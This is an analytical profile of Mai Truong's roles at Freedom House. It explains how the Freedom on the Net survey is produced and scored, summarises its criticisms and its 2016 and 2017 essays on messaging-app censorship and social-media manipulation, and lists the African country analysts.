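# Mai Truong's work on internet freedom at Freedom House

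## Freedom on the Net and how it is produced

Mai Truong joined Freedom House, an American research and advocacy organisation, in 2012 to help expand Freedom on the Net, its annual global survey of internet freedom. Truong edited the survey's reports on African countries, helped write its opening essays, and later moved into research management. Most of the public record of that work consists of credits in the survey, which are hard to interpret without knowing who drafted the text and who decided the scores.

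Eleanor Roosevelt, the politician Wendell Willkie and other Americans founded Freedom House in 1941 because they were worried about threats to democracy. Its best-known publication is Freedom in the World, which has rated political rights and civil liberties in every country since 1972. Freedom on the Net applies the same idea to the internet, giving each country a score and a written explanation of it. Each edition is named after its year of publication and covers roughly the twelve months to the May before publication. It opens with an overview essay on the findings across all countries and includes a separate country report on each.

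### From draft to published score

The 2013 edition is a useful example because Freedom House printed the full method in it and named most of the people involved. *Freedom on the Net 2013* (Kelly, Truong and colleagues, 2013) describes a process that began with more than 70 researchers outside the organisation, nearly all of them based in the countries they covered. They read the relevant laws, tested whether selected websites would load and interviewed local sources. These country analysts included a law professor in Istanbul for Turkey, a blogger for Georgia and a media policy project at the London School of Economics for the United Kingdom.

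The analysts submitted draft scores, which Freedom House reviewed in five regional meetings and many conference calls. Staff and local experts debated each item and adjusted the scores using coding guidelines. Staff then checked all the scores a final time to make sure they were roughly comparable across countries.

The staff was small for a survey of 60 countries. Sanja Kelly directed the project, with four research analysts and a senior research assistant. Most of them had a region in their title; Truong's was Africa. The staff edited the country reports, made field visits and ran workshops abroad. For a few countries, including China and India, a staff member also did the analysis.

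So several people had worked on each score before it was published, and a regional editor's name on the edition doesn't show which scores that editor changed. The edition lists only final scores, so an outsider can't tell whether a review meeting changed a country's score by one point or by ten. In 2013, 13 of the 60 country reports came from researchers who asked for anonymity. Going by the contributor list in Freedom House's *Acknowledgements* (2019), the figure was 24 of 65 in the 2019 edition. There is good reason for the anonymity, since some of these people could go to prison for the work, but readers can't look up who made the first judgement for over a third of the countries in that edition.

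### The scoring, with Burma as an example

The method has 21 questions and nearly 100 sub-points, which list what the analyst should consider under each question. A typical question is worth three to six points. One four-point question concerns manipulation of online content, and one of its sub-points in 2013 was whether the government employed people to post remarks in its favour. Throughout the survey, "pro-government commentators" means people covertly paid to steer online discussion in this way.

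In 2013 points worked like penalty points. A country with a perfectly free internet would have scored 0 and the worst possible case 100. Totals from 0 to 30 earned the label Free, 31 to 60 Partly Free, and 61 to 100 Not Free. Burma's result broke down like this:

| Category | Possible points | Burma, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles to access | 0–25 | 20 |
| Limits on content | 0–35 | 16 |
| Violations of user rights | 0–40 | 26 |
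| Total | 0–100 | 62 (Not Free) |

The Burma country report in Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2013* (2013) describes very poor internet access. A state monopoly kept prices high and quality low, and the International Telecommunication Union estimated that 1 percent of the population was online. When the government offered SIM cards at $2 in 2013, it distributed them by lottery. In one neighbourhood, more than 2,500 people applied for 114 cards, which were soon being resold for 40 to 60 times the official price of 1,500 kyat.

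The country had changed in how it restricted content. In August 2012 the government ended nearly five decades of pre-publication censorship. That month the OpenNet Initiative, a research project that tested for blocked sites, found only 5 of 541 political web addresses blocked, and by December Freedom House's own testers could open those five as well. Self-censorship persisted, however, and the military government's laws still allowed the authorities to punish people for what they posted. Those laws presumably explain much of the 26 points the country received for user rights in a year of reform.

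Burma's score improved from 75 in the previous edition to 62 in 2013, the largest improvement of any country that year, but its label remained Not Free. Iran, at 91, had the same label, while Thailand, at 60, was Partly Free. Because the labels are coarse, the subtotals are usually more informative.

Freedom House reversed the scale in the 2019 edition to match Freedom in the World, so 100 now means most free and earlier scores can't be compared directly with later ones. Subtracting an older total from 100 converts it to the new scale, so Burma's 62 becomes 38. According to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology*, a score of 70 or above is now Free, 40 to 69 is Partly Free, and 39 or below is Not Free, so Burma remains Not Free after the conversion.

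The United States scored 17 in 2013 and 73 in 2026, which looks like a change of 56 points without the conversion. The 2013 score converts to 83, so the country actually lost ten points.

Subtraction corrects only the direction of the scale. Freedom House has also reworded the questions over time. In 2013, one six-point question was about how successfully people had used the internet to mobilise. The current version is about whether conditions hinder them from doing so. A gap of two or three points between editions a decade apart is therefore probably weak evidence of a change in internet freedom.

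Freedom House also expanded the list of countries, from 15 in a 2009 pilot to 47 in the 2012 edition and 60 in 2013, just after Truong arrived. *Privatizing Censorship, Eroding Privacy* (2015) covered 65, and the total was still 65 in 2019, when those countries had 87 percent of the world's internet users. Freedom House did not select the countries at random but chose them for the size of their online population, their regional or global importance and the distinctiveness of their internet policies.

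### Objections to the survey

In *Freedom Is Not Free License* (2020), Robert Atkinson and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, reviewed the American score question by question and disagreed with most of what they found, including the use of expert judgement. They thought the wording was too loose. For example, the United States lost two of six points for diversity of internet providers partly because "many" consumers have only one choice of broadband company, but "many" was not defined. A single outside researcher had prepared the American chapter, and they thought that researcher's earlier post at another think tank had influenced it. They also argued that Freedom House was treating contested policy positions, on telecom mergers or net neutrality (the rule that providers treat all traffic alike), as matters of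 freedom. And they considered it perverse to mark the United States down for cyberattacks by Russia and China.

Freedom House's answer has to be inferred from its general description of the method. Up to 2024, the outside author drafted the scores, which participants in a regional meeting and then the staff reviewed. The survey rates the rights people enjoy in practice, whoever undermines them. Freedom House accepts that governments may restrict some things online if the restrictions are lawful, necessary and proportionate.

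The cyberattack objection fails if the aim is to describe what users experience, because a hacked activist is worse off whether the hackers are at home or abroad. ITIF also suggested that Freedom House regards any penalty for online conduct as a violation, even for child pornography or hacking, but the 2013 checklist had expressly excluded laws against both. The objection about contested policy is stronger. Net neutrality is written into the checklist, and a reviewer who thinks the rule is a mistake would score the same facts differently, however many meetings took place. But these disputes shift scores by only a few points among countries that are already near the top. Atkinson and McLaughlin accept that China's violations are severe, and nothing in their argument would much improve Burma's score of 62.

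Another concern is whether experts get the facts right. *Is remote measurement a better assessment of internet censorship than expert analysis*, a paper for aid donors, compared two expert-based sources, Freedom House and the V-Dem project, with two that log specific incidents using software and user reports, which people then check. The second approach less often recorded censorship where there was none. Expert analysis was less likely to miss censorship, and it did better in very repressive countries, where outsiders can verify little. That trade-off seems fair for a survey intended partly for advocacy, but less so for a donor who needs a figure that will stand up to challenge. The two approaches overlap in practice, since the Burma report relied on technical tests for its claims about blocking.

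The US State Department's human rights bureau, the Dutch foreign ministry and Google paid for the 2013 edition. ITIF wanted the State Department to stop funding the survey unless Freedom House narrowed it to core abuses such as political blocking and the prosecution of online speech. The complaint was unusual because ITIF thought the survey was too hard on the US government, which was helping to pay for it.

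The Wire's *What Happens When Internet Freedom Reports are Themselves Not Free*, published in India in November 2015, discussed a letter in which the National Legal and Policy Center, a US group, accused Google of laundering its influence through the survey. The Wire considered the argument from funding alone shallow and was more troubled by an outlook it called US-centric. Freedom House had treated Russian demands to keep Russians' data inside Russia as a surveillance risk. The Wire took this to imply that the data would be safer on American soil, two years after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance.

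The Wire quotes no response from Freedom House, but the organisation has a standing response about its funding in general. The 2013 edition states that Freedom House alone is responsible for the content, and Freedom House's *FOTN 2018 Acknowledgements* (2018) repeat this. Freedom House's *Acknowledgements* (2025) go further, stating that donors have "no influence" over the content and that private American donations pay for all work on the United States.

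Outsiders can't verify a promise like that, but they can look at the scores. In 2013, when the survey had State Department funding, the American score worsened by five points, largely because of reports about surveillance. Only India's worsened more. This is evidence against crude interference. It is much weaker evidence against The Wire's point, since a shared outlook on what threatens the internet would affect the choice of questions even if the American score worsened every year.

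### After the US grant

The argument about State Department money is now mostly historical, because the US government terminated its multiyear grant for the survey on 4 March 2025, during a wider freeze on foreign assistance. Tech Policy Press' *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year* (2025) reports that the survey had been substantially US-funded for years and that Freedom House laid off staff. The organisation continued the survey with support from other donors, including the Dutch foreign ministry, Google and the Internet Society.

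The 2025 edition still covered 72 countries, but Freedom House changed how it produced the report, citing budget constraints. Staff now did the research and reviewed the scores, consulting independent experts on the scores of most countries. They also wrote summaries of key developments, where outside authors had once drafted full narrative reports. This replaced the arrangement Truong had worked in, where a country analyst drafted and a regional editor edited. The regional review meetings, which had been a good part of the answer to critics of expert judgement, are also absent from the published description of the process.

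Freedom House cut coverage a year later, launching the 2026 edition on 22 October 2026 with 38 countries after pausing work on the other 34. Vesteinsson (2026) explains in the edition's overview essay, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, that the remaining countries represent a range of regions, regime types and forms of internet control. At the launch event, Vesteinsson said that these countries have about 71 percent of the world's internet users. Hendrix (2026) published a transcript of the event in *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet*.

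The edition covers June 2025 to May 2026. Conditions worsened in 16 of the 38 countries and improved in 8. Iran declined the most, after a nationwide shutdown of about 88 days, the longest the survey has recorded. Bangladesh improved the most, and Estonia had the freest internet. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026) note in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* that only 9.1 percent of the world's internet users live in countries rated Free.

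Vesteinsson counts 2026 as the 16th consecutive year of decline in global internet freedom. During that period, the number of countries Freedom House covered grew from 47 to 72 and then shrank to 38, so the count is better evidence that internet freedom has kept declining than of how much it has declined worldwide.

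## Posts held at Freedom House

Before joining Freedom House, Truong was an advocacy coordinator at Action Against Hunger, an international aid organisation, and assisted with research at Yale University on women's rights and land access in rural Uganda, according to the Freedom House staff page *Mai Truong*. Truong majored in international studies at the University of California, San Diego, and later earned a master's at Yale in international relations. Freedom House gives no dates, so it isn't clear whether the Uganda research was part of the master's degree. None of this background concerns the internet, and its closest link to the later career is Africa, which became Truong's region on the survey within about a year.

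### Editing and analysis, 2012 and 2013

Truong had joined Freedom House by 24 September 2012, the date of *Freedom on the Net 2012* (Kelly, Cook and Truong, 2012), which lists Truong as staff editor. The research team had only two other members, Kelly and Sarah Cook, who handled Asia. The edition covered 47 countries, up from 37 in 2011, which averages about 16 country reports per team member.

The three also did research and analysis, made field visits to Turkey, Malaysia and South Africa, and ran training workshops abroad. Freedom House credits all these duties to the whole team, so it is hard to tell from the title which ones Truong did. Truong probably did some of each, since the team had only three people.

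In 2013 Truong's title became Research Analyst (Africa) and Staff Editor. Kelly and colleagues now had a team of six to cover 60 countries, an average of ten reports each. "Africa" presumably meant the countries south of the Sahara, because another analyst, Adrian Shahbaz, covered the Middle East and North Africa.

Truong was the only member of the 2013 team with two titles. Keeping the title "staff editor" may mean that Truong still edited reports from other regions, but Freedom House doesn't describe the duties of each title separately. As an analyst, Truong provided the original analysis for the Angola report, which an outside researcher would normally have done. The team also made a field visit to Uganda that year. Truong had done research there earlier, but Freedom House doesn't say which staff members went on the visit.

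### Program manager

Truong's job titles in 2014 and 2015 are uncertain. Truong was on the team for the 2014 edition of *Freedom on the Net* (Kelly, Earp and colleagues, 2014) and the 2015 edition (Kelly, Truong and colleagues, 2015). The Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe, which catalogued both editions, lists the team members but does not give their job titles.

Truong became a program manager after the 2013 edition and no later than the 2016 one. The order of the names doesn't narrow this down much. Truong was second in both 2013 and 2015, and last in 2014, when the names after Kelly's were alphabetical.

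Freedom House's *FOTN 2016 Acknowledgements* (2016) list Truong as Program Manager (Africa), directly after Kelly. Freedom House's *FOTN 2017 Acknowledgements* (2017) give the title as Program Manager, Africa Editor. This was probably not a new job, because Freedom House changed everyone else's regional label in the same way that year. Shahbaz, for example, went from "Research Manager (MENA)" to "Research Manager, MENA Editor". The new wording makes it clearer that the regional part of these jobs was editing. By then an anonymous outside researcher was the analyst for Angola.

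Neither list describes a program manager's duties. At organisations that depend on grants, program managers often handle budgets, contracts, deadlines and reports to donors. If Truong did this work, which is only a guess from the title, the move into management began while Truong was still editing reports on Africa, well before the first director title.

### Research director

Freedom House's 2018 team list doesn't include Kelly or Kelly's former title, Director, Freedom on the Net. It instead lists Truong as Research Director, Strategy and Management, and Shahbaz as Research Director, Technology and Democracy. They seem to have divided Kelly's job, with Shahbaz responsible for the subject and Truong for running the work, though Freedom House doesn't explain the arrangement.

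Truong's title no longer included "Africa" at this point. That is weak evidence that Truong had stopped editing African reports, because nobody on the 2018 team had a region in their title. The team had also shrunk to four people for 65 countries, about the same ratio as in 2012, so both directors may well have continued to edit country reports. They had some help, since Freedom House separately credited Tyler Roylance with editing the report and two other people with research assistance.

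Truong and Shahbaz kept their titles in 2019, when Freedom House listed Shahbaz first on a team of six, though the change in order may only be alphabetical. They were the only members of the 2013 team still on the survey's staff. Laura Reed, another analyst from that team, was now writing the United States report as an independent researcher.

The staff list for a later edition has Shahbaz at the top and doesn't include Truong. By June 2026, Shahbaz was vice president for research and analysis, and Truong had moved into managing the research department and then out of research.

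The table lists Truong's titles in order as far as the sources allow. Each year is that of the edition where the title appeared, so Truong may have started the job earlier.

| Year | Title | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Staff Editor | Kelly and colleagues |
| 2013 | Research Analyst (Africa) and Staff Editor | Kelly and colleagues |
| 2014 | On the team, title uncertain | Kelly and colleagues |
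| 2015 | On the team, title uncertain | Kelly and colleagues |
| 2016 | Program Manager (Africa) | Freedom House |
| 2017 | Program Manager, Africa Editor | Freedom House |
| 2018 | Research Director, Strategy and Management | Freedom House |
| 2019 | Research Director, Strategy and Management | Freedom House |
| Undated | Director for Research Operations | Freedom House, staff page |
| Undated | Director, Operations and Inclusion | Freedom House, photo caption on the staff page |
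| Undated | Director, Talent & Culture | Freedom House, staff page |

### The undated titles

As Director for Research Operations, Truong managed "various aspects of the Research department's projects and teams", according to the Freedom House staff page. This job appears to have been broader than running Freedom on the Net, because Freedom House's research also includes Freedom in the World and other studies.

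As Director of Talent & Culture, the next post on the page, Truong led work on the organisation's culture and employee learning, and supported general human resources work. At some point Freedom House also appointed a vice president for talent and culture, Christian Bowman, to lead efforts to develop a new human resources strategy for its staff in the United States and abroad. A director in that department would normally report to the vice president, but it isn't clear whether Truong and Bowman were there at the same time.

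The staff page doesn't mention "Research Director, Strategy and Management", the title Truong held in 2018 and 2019. This may have been the same job as Director for Research Operations under another name. The description of the operations job would suit either title, and Freedom House was not strict about titles. In the 2012 edition, for instance, Cook is "Asia research analyst" on one page and "Senior Research Analyst" on the next. Truong may instead have held the two posts one after the other, with the earlier one left off the page. The page also leaves out the program manager job, which Truong certainly held, so the omission alone doesn't show that the two titles were for the same job. The first explanation seems slightly more likely, but either way Truong was managing research by 2018.

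The photo caption, "Director, Operations and Inclusion", conflicts with the page's heading, "Former Director, Talent & Culture". The caption is probably an old title that nobody updated. The same thing seems to have happened on Freedom House's list of experts, where the caption for Camaran Pipes is "Director, Asia programs" but the title beneath is "Director, Global Programs and Strategic Initiatives". Truong's biography is also outdated in describing Freedom on the Net as a survey of 65 countries, since it had grown to 72 by 2025.

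If the caption gives an older title, Truong probably held it between the other two. "Operations" matches the research post, and "inclusion" is closer to the human resources work that followed. Truong may therefore have taken on staff matters gradually before leaving research management. But the caption is the only evidence for this intermediate step, and it could instead be a late name for the research operations job.

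### Departure

Truong has left Freedom House, whose staff page now puts "former" before Truong's last title. The organisation gives no departure date, but Truong was still a research director when the 2019 edition came out and was not on the list of experts by June 2026. The departure probably came well after 2019, because Truong first had to move into the talent and culture post and spend some time in it.

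Freedom House laid off staff after losing its US grant in 2025, which falls within that period, but there is no evidence that Truong was among them. The organisation does not give a reason for the departure or name a later employer. Mai Truong is a common name, so a profile can be matched to this Truong only if it mentions Freedom House. No such profile has been found, and Truong's later work is unknown.

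## Editions that credit Truong as editor or author

Freedom House credited Truong in every edition of Freedom on the Net from 2012 to 2020, though Truong's job title changed several times. Truong's strongest credits are as co-author of the 2016 and 2017 overview essays.

| Edition | Truong's credit | Who signed the overview essay |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Editor, one of three | Sanja Kelly and Sarah Cook |
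| 2013 | Editor, one of six | Kelly |
| 2014 | Research and editorial team | Unconfirmed |
| 2015 | Research and editorial team | Unconfirmed |
| 2016 | Co-author of the essay | Kelly, Truong, Adrian Shahbaz and Madeline Earp |
| 2017 | Co-author of the essay | Kelly, Truong, Shahbaz, Earp and Jessica White |
| 2018 | Research and writing | Shahbaz |
| 2019 | Staff team | Unconfirmed |
| 2020 | Feedback on the summary of findings | Shahbaz and Allie Funk |

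### What each credit shows

The title pages of the 2012 and 2013 editions list all the members of the research team, and no one else, as editors, including the senior research assistant in 2013. The credit therefore shows little more than that Truong belonged to the team. Freedom House still used "editor" this way in the 2020 edition, where the recommended citation names the six staff members as editors but the acknowledgements say that four other people edited the text.

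It is unclear whether Truong co-wrote the 2014 and 2015 essays. Being on the "research and editorial team" doesn't show that someone co-wrote the essay, and the web page for Freedom House's *Tightening the Net* (2014) lists no author. Kelly wrote the 2013 essay alone and the 2016 essay with three colleagues, so joint writing could have begun in 2014, 2015 or 2016.

Freedom House credited Truong with research and writing in 2018, but only Shahbaz signed that year's essay. A missing byline therefore doesn't rule out a contribution, and Truong may have drafted parts of the earlier essays without signing them.

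By 2020 Truong was no longer on the survey's staff list, but Freedom House thanked Truong and six others for feedback on the summary of findings. One of the six was Arch Puddington, whom Freedom House had thanked as vice president for research in the 2012 and 2013 editions. Isabel Linzer advised on sub-Saharan Africa, Truong's old region. The list of people thanked for feedback doesn't give their jobs, but Truong was probably still at Freedom House and commenting on a draft from outside the survey team.

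Truong has no known later credit. She is not among the six editors of *Freedom on the Net 2025* (Vesteinsson, Baker and colleagues, 2025), and Vesteinsson alone signed the 2026 essay.

The joint bylines of 2016 and 2017 don't show who wrote which passage, so the findings below are credited to all the authors together. Any of them could have chosen the African examples, even though Truong was managing the reports on Africa, because the essays draw on all the country reports. Truong's name comes second both times, out of alphabetical order, which probably reflects seniority.

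### The 2016 essay on messaging apps

Freedom House's *Silencing the Messenger* (2016), credited to four authors, argues that governments had extended their censorship from public platforms such as Facebook and Twitter to private messaging and calling apps. Governments in 24 of the 65 countries it covered restricted social media or communication apps, up from 15 a year earlier. Twelve countries restricted WhatsApp, more than any other app, and ten restricted internet calling services such as Skype.

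The increase from 15 to 24 countries is partly due to timing. The edition covers June 2015 to May 2016, but its table of internet controls runs to September 2016, and three of the 24 countries acted only in those extra months. If the earlier figure covered twelve months, it is fairer to compare 15 with 21, which is still a large increase.

The authors found several motives for the restrictions, including stopping protests. Bangladesh blocked WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger after its Supreme Court upheld two death sentences for war crimes, and the longest block lasted 22 days.

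Encryption was another, because it keeps messages from the police as well as from criminals. Brazilian courts ordered WhatsApp blocked three times because it had not handed over messages for criminal investigations. Its owner, Facebook, replied that it didn't have the content. The orders affected 100 million users, and Brazil's rating fell from Free to Partly Free.

Some governments wanted to protect telephone companies from free calls. Morocco's regulator suspended internet calling on mobile networks in January 2016. The authors suspected the influence of Etisalat, a telecoms company from the United Arab Emirates that had bought a majority stake in Morocco's largest operator. The Emirates had itself blocked calling features to protect state-owned companies. In an early restriction of this kind, the American company AT&T barred internet calls over its wireless data network on the first iPhones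 in 2007.

The essay's title fits only some of the cases, because a government that blocks Skype to protect phone revenue isn't trying to silence anyone. The authors answer that the effect on users can be much the same. In the Emirates, where noncitizens are 88 percent of the population, the blocks made it harder for migrant workers to organise or get help from home. Including such blocks fits the survey's method, but it means the count of 24 isn't a count of governments suppressing dissent.

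Arrests were more common than blocking. Police in 38 countries arrested people for what they did on social media, compared with 21 countries where they arrested people for content on news sites or blogs. Some people were prosecuted over messages that reached few others. A Russian engineer, Andrey Bubeyev, got two years in prison for reposting material that showed Crimea as part of Ukraine, which he had shared with 12 contacts. In Thailand, prosecutors charged an activist's mother with insulting the monarchy over her one-word reply to a private message that police said she should have objected to.

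The essay also includes a more hopeful finding, that online activism had a tangible result at least once in over two-thirds of the countries. Kyrgyzstan's parliament dropped a plan to spend about $40,000 on 120 new chairs after a campaign on Twitter. In the besieged Syrian town of Madaya, doctors used WhatsApp to guide a veterinarian through a caesarean section that delivered twins. However, a country needed only one success to be counted, and its overall score could still have fallen.

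The authors propose few remedies of their own. They warn against laws that force companies to build a way around encryption. The one practical precaution they report came from companies and activists, who recommended using code-generating apps instead of the login codes that many apps send by text message. Phone networks don't encrypt text messages, and state agents in several countries had tried to intercept the codes to get into activists' accounts.

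### The 2017 essay on manipulating social media

A year later, in *Manipulating Social Media to Undermine Democracy*, Kelly, Truong and colleagues (2017) examined governments that add content to the internet instead of removing it. They argue that this is harder to detect and fight than website blocking. A government that secretly pays people to praise it can then cite the apparent public support to justify a crackdown on the opposition.

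The edition identifies three aims of the manipulation: faking grassroots support for the government, smearing its opponents, and steering conversation away from awkward subjects. It counts several tactics separately, and a country can appear under more than one.

| Tactic | Countries, out of 65 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-government commentators | 30 | Former members of a Philippine "keyboard army" said they could earn $10 a day running fake accounts |
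| Automated accounts, or bots | At least 20 | Backers of Mexico's president used an estimated 75,000 |
| Fake news around elections or referendums | At least 16 | Kenyans shared false stories carrying the logos of CNN and the BBC |
| Hijacked accounts or news sites | At least 9 | Hackers in Belarus used a protest organiser's Facebook account to discourage people from attending |

In Mexico, when critics started a hashtag about a protest or a corruption scandal, bots promoted rival hashtags until the original dropped out of the top ten topics. Bots could also flood the original hashtag with irrelevant posts that buried useful information. According to the authors, this kept some peaceful protesters from finding maps of police activity and safe exits, and they met with excessive force.

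The evidence on commentators is uneven and came mostly from investigative journalists, leaked government documents and academic research. In Vietnam, a propaganda official had admitted to running a team of hundreds, which is about as strong as such evidence gets. Turkey's ruling party allegedly had 6,000 commentators working for it, and researchers generally infer that bots are present from patterns of posting. The edition mostly marks these differences with words like "reportedly", but its totals count a leak and an admission equally.

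The most prominent finding was that manipulation and disinformation had played an important role in elections in at least 18 countries, including the United States. The authors acknowledge Russia's interference in the American election but stress that most governments that used these methods did so at home, to stay in power, which was a useful correction when so much attention was on Russia. They don't estimate how many votes the manipulation changed, and "important role" is their judgement. Some of the false stories about the American election had no political purpose, as teenagers in Macedonia wrote them to earn advertising money.

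Kelly and colleagues proposed teaching people to recognise misleading news and making political advertising at least as transparent online as offline. They also wanted technology companies to review the algorithms that select news and to disable more bots and fake accounts used for antidemocratic ends.

They were wary of going further, because governments in at least 14 countries had restricted internet freedom in the name of fighting manipulation. Ukraine blocked VKontakte, its most popular social network, because it was Russian-owned. They also criticised a new German law under which companies could be fined up to €50 million for failing to remove illegal content. They argued that companies might delete lawful posts to be safe, because no judge was involved.

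The two essays are in tension over encrypted apps. The 2016 essay defends them as a refuge for activists, while the 2017 essay notes that false information is even harder to detect on WhatsApp and Telegram, where many people get their news. A company can't easily remove propaganda from private messages it can't read. The 2017 essay calls for local solutions suited to each country but doesn't describe any in detail, so its remedies suit Facebook and Twitter much better than the apps in the earlier essay.

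### How far pro-government commentators spread

The number of countries with pro-government commentators is one of the few figures that connects the editions Truong worked on.

| Edition | Countries with commentators | Countries covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 | 47 | 30% |
| 2013 | 22 | 60 | 37% |
| 2016, as the 2017 essay gives it | 23 | 65 | 35% |
| 2016, in that edition's own table | 26 | 65 | 40% |
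| 2017 | 30 | 65 | 46% |

The two figures for 2016 conflict, and 26 is probably correct. The 2016 table also gives the number of controls in use in each country. Those numbers add up to 224, and the totals for each type of control add up to 224 only if the total for commentators is 26. The 2017 essay correctly repeats the table's figures for network shutdowns, physical attacks and cyberattacks, so the mismatch affects only the figure for commentators.

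The 2017 essay also states that the number of governments using commentators had risen every year since 2009. Three annual increases from 22 in 2013 would have brought the number to at least 25 by 2016, which rules out 23. Freedom House may have dropped three countries after reviewing the evidence, but the essay doesn't mention a revision. If the 2016 figure was 26, the increase in 2017 was four countries instead of seven.

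The changing list of countries matters most between 2012 and 2013, when Freedom House added 13. At least one of them, Ecuador, had commentators, while others, such as Iceland and Japan, were unlikely to. The totals could reflect no increase among the original 47 countries or an increase from 14 to 21. The number of countries stayed at 65 from 2016 to 2017, so the increase between those years is better evidence of a real change.

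Better detection is harder to correct for. A country enters the count when someone exposes the practice, and many more journalists and academics were looking for it after the 2016 American election. Some of the governments in the 2017 count had probably been paying commentators for years. The 2012 edition has a small bias in the other direction because it covered 17 months, which left more time for cases to surface. The practice probably did spread between 2012 and 2017, but by less than the recorded rise from 30 to 46 percent.

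The counts also don't measure scale, because each country counts once. In 2012, Kelly and colleagues cited estimates of hundreds of thousands of paid commentators in China and about 1,000 recruited bloggers in Cuba.

Freedom House's 2023 edition counted commentators in at least 47 of 70 countries, or 67 percent. That is 17 more countries than in the earlier count, and the five countries added to the list can't explain the whole increase. Detection had presumably improved again, but it is hard to attribute an increase of that size to detection alone.

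The 2023 edition also reported that people had used generative AI (tools that produce text, images or audio on request) in at least 16 countries to sow doubt, smear opponents or influence public debate. This count is separate from the 47, and the users weren't necessarily governments. The purposes are close to those in the 2017 essay, but software can now write much of what the Philippine operation had to pay people by the day to post.

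In *Freedom on the Net 2025*, Vesteinsson and Baker called the internet "more manipulated today than ever before". Vesteinsson's main finding on AI in the 2026 edition is that governments had mostly passed narrow rules on AI-generated content, meant to curb impersonation and harassment and to protect children. The rules addressed real problems, but officials abused some of the laws to restrict speech, much as the 2017 edition had found with earlier measures against manipulation. Any 2026 count of commentators can be compared fairly with earlier years only if the earlier counts cover the same 38 countries.

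## African country reports, their analysts and Truong's press comments

Truong's "Africa" covered ten countries in 2013 and twelve in 2016 and 2017. It appears to have included Sudan, which could instead have been part of Shahbaz's region, the Middle East and North Africa. Kelly and colleagues wrote in 2013 that all ten African countries in the survey had stepped up their online monitoring, and the total is ten only if it includes Sudan and excludes Egypt, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia.

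Freedom House added The Gambia and Zambia in 2014, but the countries it covered still made up only about a quarter of sub-Saharan Africa and leaned towards English-speaking ones. Senegal, Ivory Coast and the rest of French-speaking West Africa were missing. oAfrica's *Report finds declining global Internet freedom*, a summary on a website about the internet in Africa, attributed the gaps to a probable lack of resources.

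### The analysts

The table shows each country's analysts, taken from the contributor lists by Kelly and colleagues for 2013 and by Freedom House for 2016 and 2017.

| Country | 2013 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angola | Truong | Anonymous | Anonymous |
| Ethiopia | Anonymous | Anonymous | Anonymous |
| The Gambia | Not covered | Anonymous | Demba Kandeh |
| Kenya | Grace Githaiga | Grace Githaiga | Moses Karanja |
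| Malawi | Gregory Gondwe | Gregory Gondwe | Gregory Gondwe |
| Nigeria | 'Gbenga Sesan | 'Gbenga Sesan | 'Gbenga Sesan |
| Rwanda | Anonymous | Anonymous | Anonymous |
| South Africa | Alex Comninos | Zororo Mavindidze | Zororo Mavindidze |
| Sudan | Girifna | Anonymous | Azaz Elshami |
| Uganda | Peter Mwesige, Grace Natabaalo and Ashnah Kalemera | Lillian Nalwoga | Lillian Nalwoga |
| Zambia | Not covered | Brenda Bukowa | Anonymous |
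| Zimbabwe | Rashweat Mukundu | Anonymous | Anonymous |

Many of the named analysts worked for groups that try to influence internet policy. Sesan ran Paradigm Initiative Nigeria, a digital rights organisation. Githaiga belonged to the Kenya ICT Action Network, a policy forum. Karanja was a researcher at the Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates online surveillance and censorship. Nalwoga was a policy officer at CIPESA, which works on internet policy in East and Southern Africa. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2024 Acknowledgements* (2024) still lists Nalwoga as the Uganda analyst.

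The others came from journalism and research. Gondwe was a Malawian reporter who had become a bureau chief at Times Media Group by 2016. Mavindidze was a senior researcher at South Africa's Freedom of Expression Institute in 2016 and was working independently a year later. Kandeh taught journalism at the University of The Gambia.

People like these know the local law and can get interviews that a researcher abroad can't. Some of them also had a stake in what they were scoring. The clearest case is Girifna, which Kelly and colleagues list as "a Sudanese non-violent resistance movement" and which wrote the 2013 report on a government it opposed. The overlap was milder in Uganda, where Nalwoga was president of the local chapter of the Internet Society, one of the survey's donors. Both facts make the editor's checking more important, though neither shows that a report was wrong.

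Truong probably coordinated this group. The contributor lists don't match editors to analysts, but the staff had divided the world by region, and only Truong's title covered Africa. None of the analysts is known to have described working with Truong. Members of the Internet Society's chapters in Kenya and Zimbabwe also read and commented on the 2016 country reports, and members in Zimbabwe and South Africa did so in 2017.

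### Why so many were anonymous

Anonymous analysts wrote two of the ten reports on sub-Saharan Africa, Truong's region, in 2013, six of the twelve in 2016 and five of the twelve in 2017. Their share of the survey's other reports hardly changed, from 11 of 50 in 2013 to 14 of 53 in both 2016 and 2017.

The rise from two to six overstates the change, because only Sudan and Zimbabwe went from a named outside analyst to an anonymous one. The Gambia was newly added, and an anonymous outsider replaced Truong, a staff member, as the analyst for Angola.

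Freedom House withholds names to protect experts in repressive environments, according to its *Freedom on the Net 2025 Acknowledgements* (2025). oAfrica's summary of findings from the 2014 edition illustrates the danger. Ethiopia arrested six members of the Zone9 blogging collective on terrorism charges. The Gambia introduced prison terms of up to 15 years for criticising the president online. In Rwanda, the editor of an independent news site fled the country after an arrest and death threats. These governments were punishing activity similar to that of a country analyst, who collects examples of official abuse and publishes them with a score.

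Names could also reappear on reports. Kandeh was named on the Gambia's 2017 report, and President Yahya Jammeh had left power that January. Freedom House doesn't give a reason, but Jammeh's departure may explain this. The country later had the second-largest improvement in Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2026* (2026). Zambia's analyst was a named university lecturer in 2016 but anonymous in 2017. That change is harder to explain, because Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2016* (2016) had just recorded an improvement there.

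Readers who distrust a resistance movement's view of Sudan can discount the 2013 report, but they can't tell whether to discount the 2016 report, because its anonymous author might have been a campaigner or a neutral academic.

### The Angola report of 2013

Truong's clearest individual contribution is the 2013 report on Angola, the survey's first on that country. According to the contributor list, Truong provided the analysis "in consultation with a range of in-country stakeholders". The report has ten pages and 50 footnotes. Like the other reports, it went through editing and score review, so its findings are Freedom House's rather than Truong's personal statements.

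Kelly and colleagues gave Angola 34 points on the old scale, where 0 was best, and rated it Partly Free. The country received 15 of a possible 25 points for obstacles to access, 6 of 35 for limits on content and 13 of 40 for violations of user rights.

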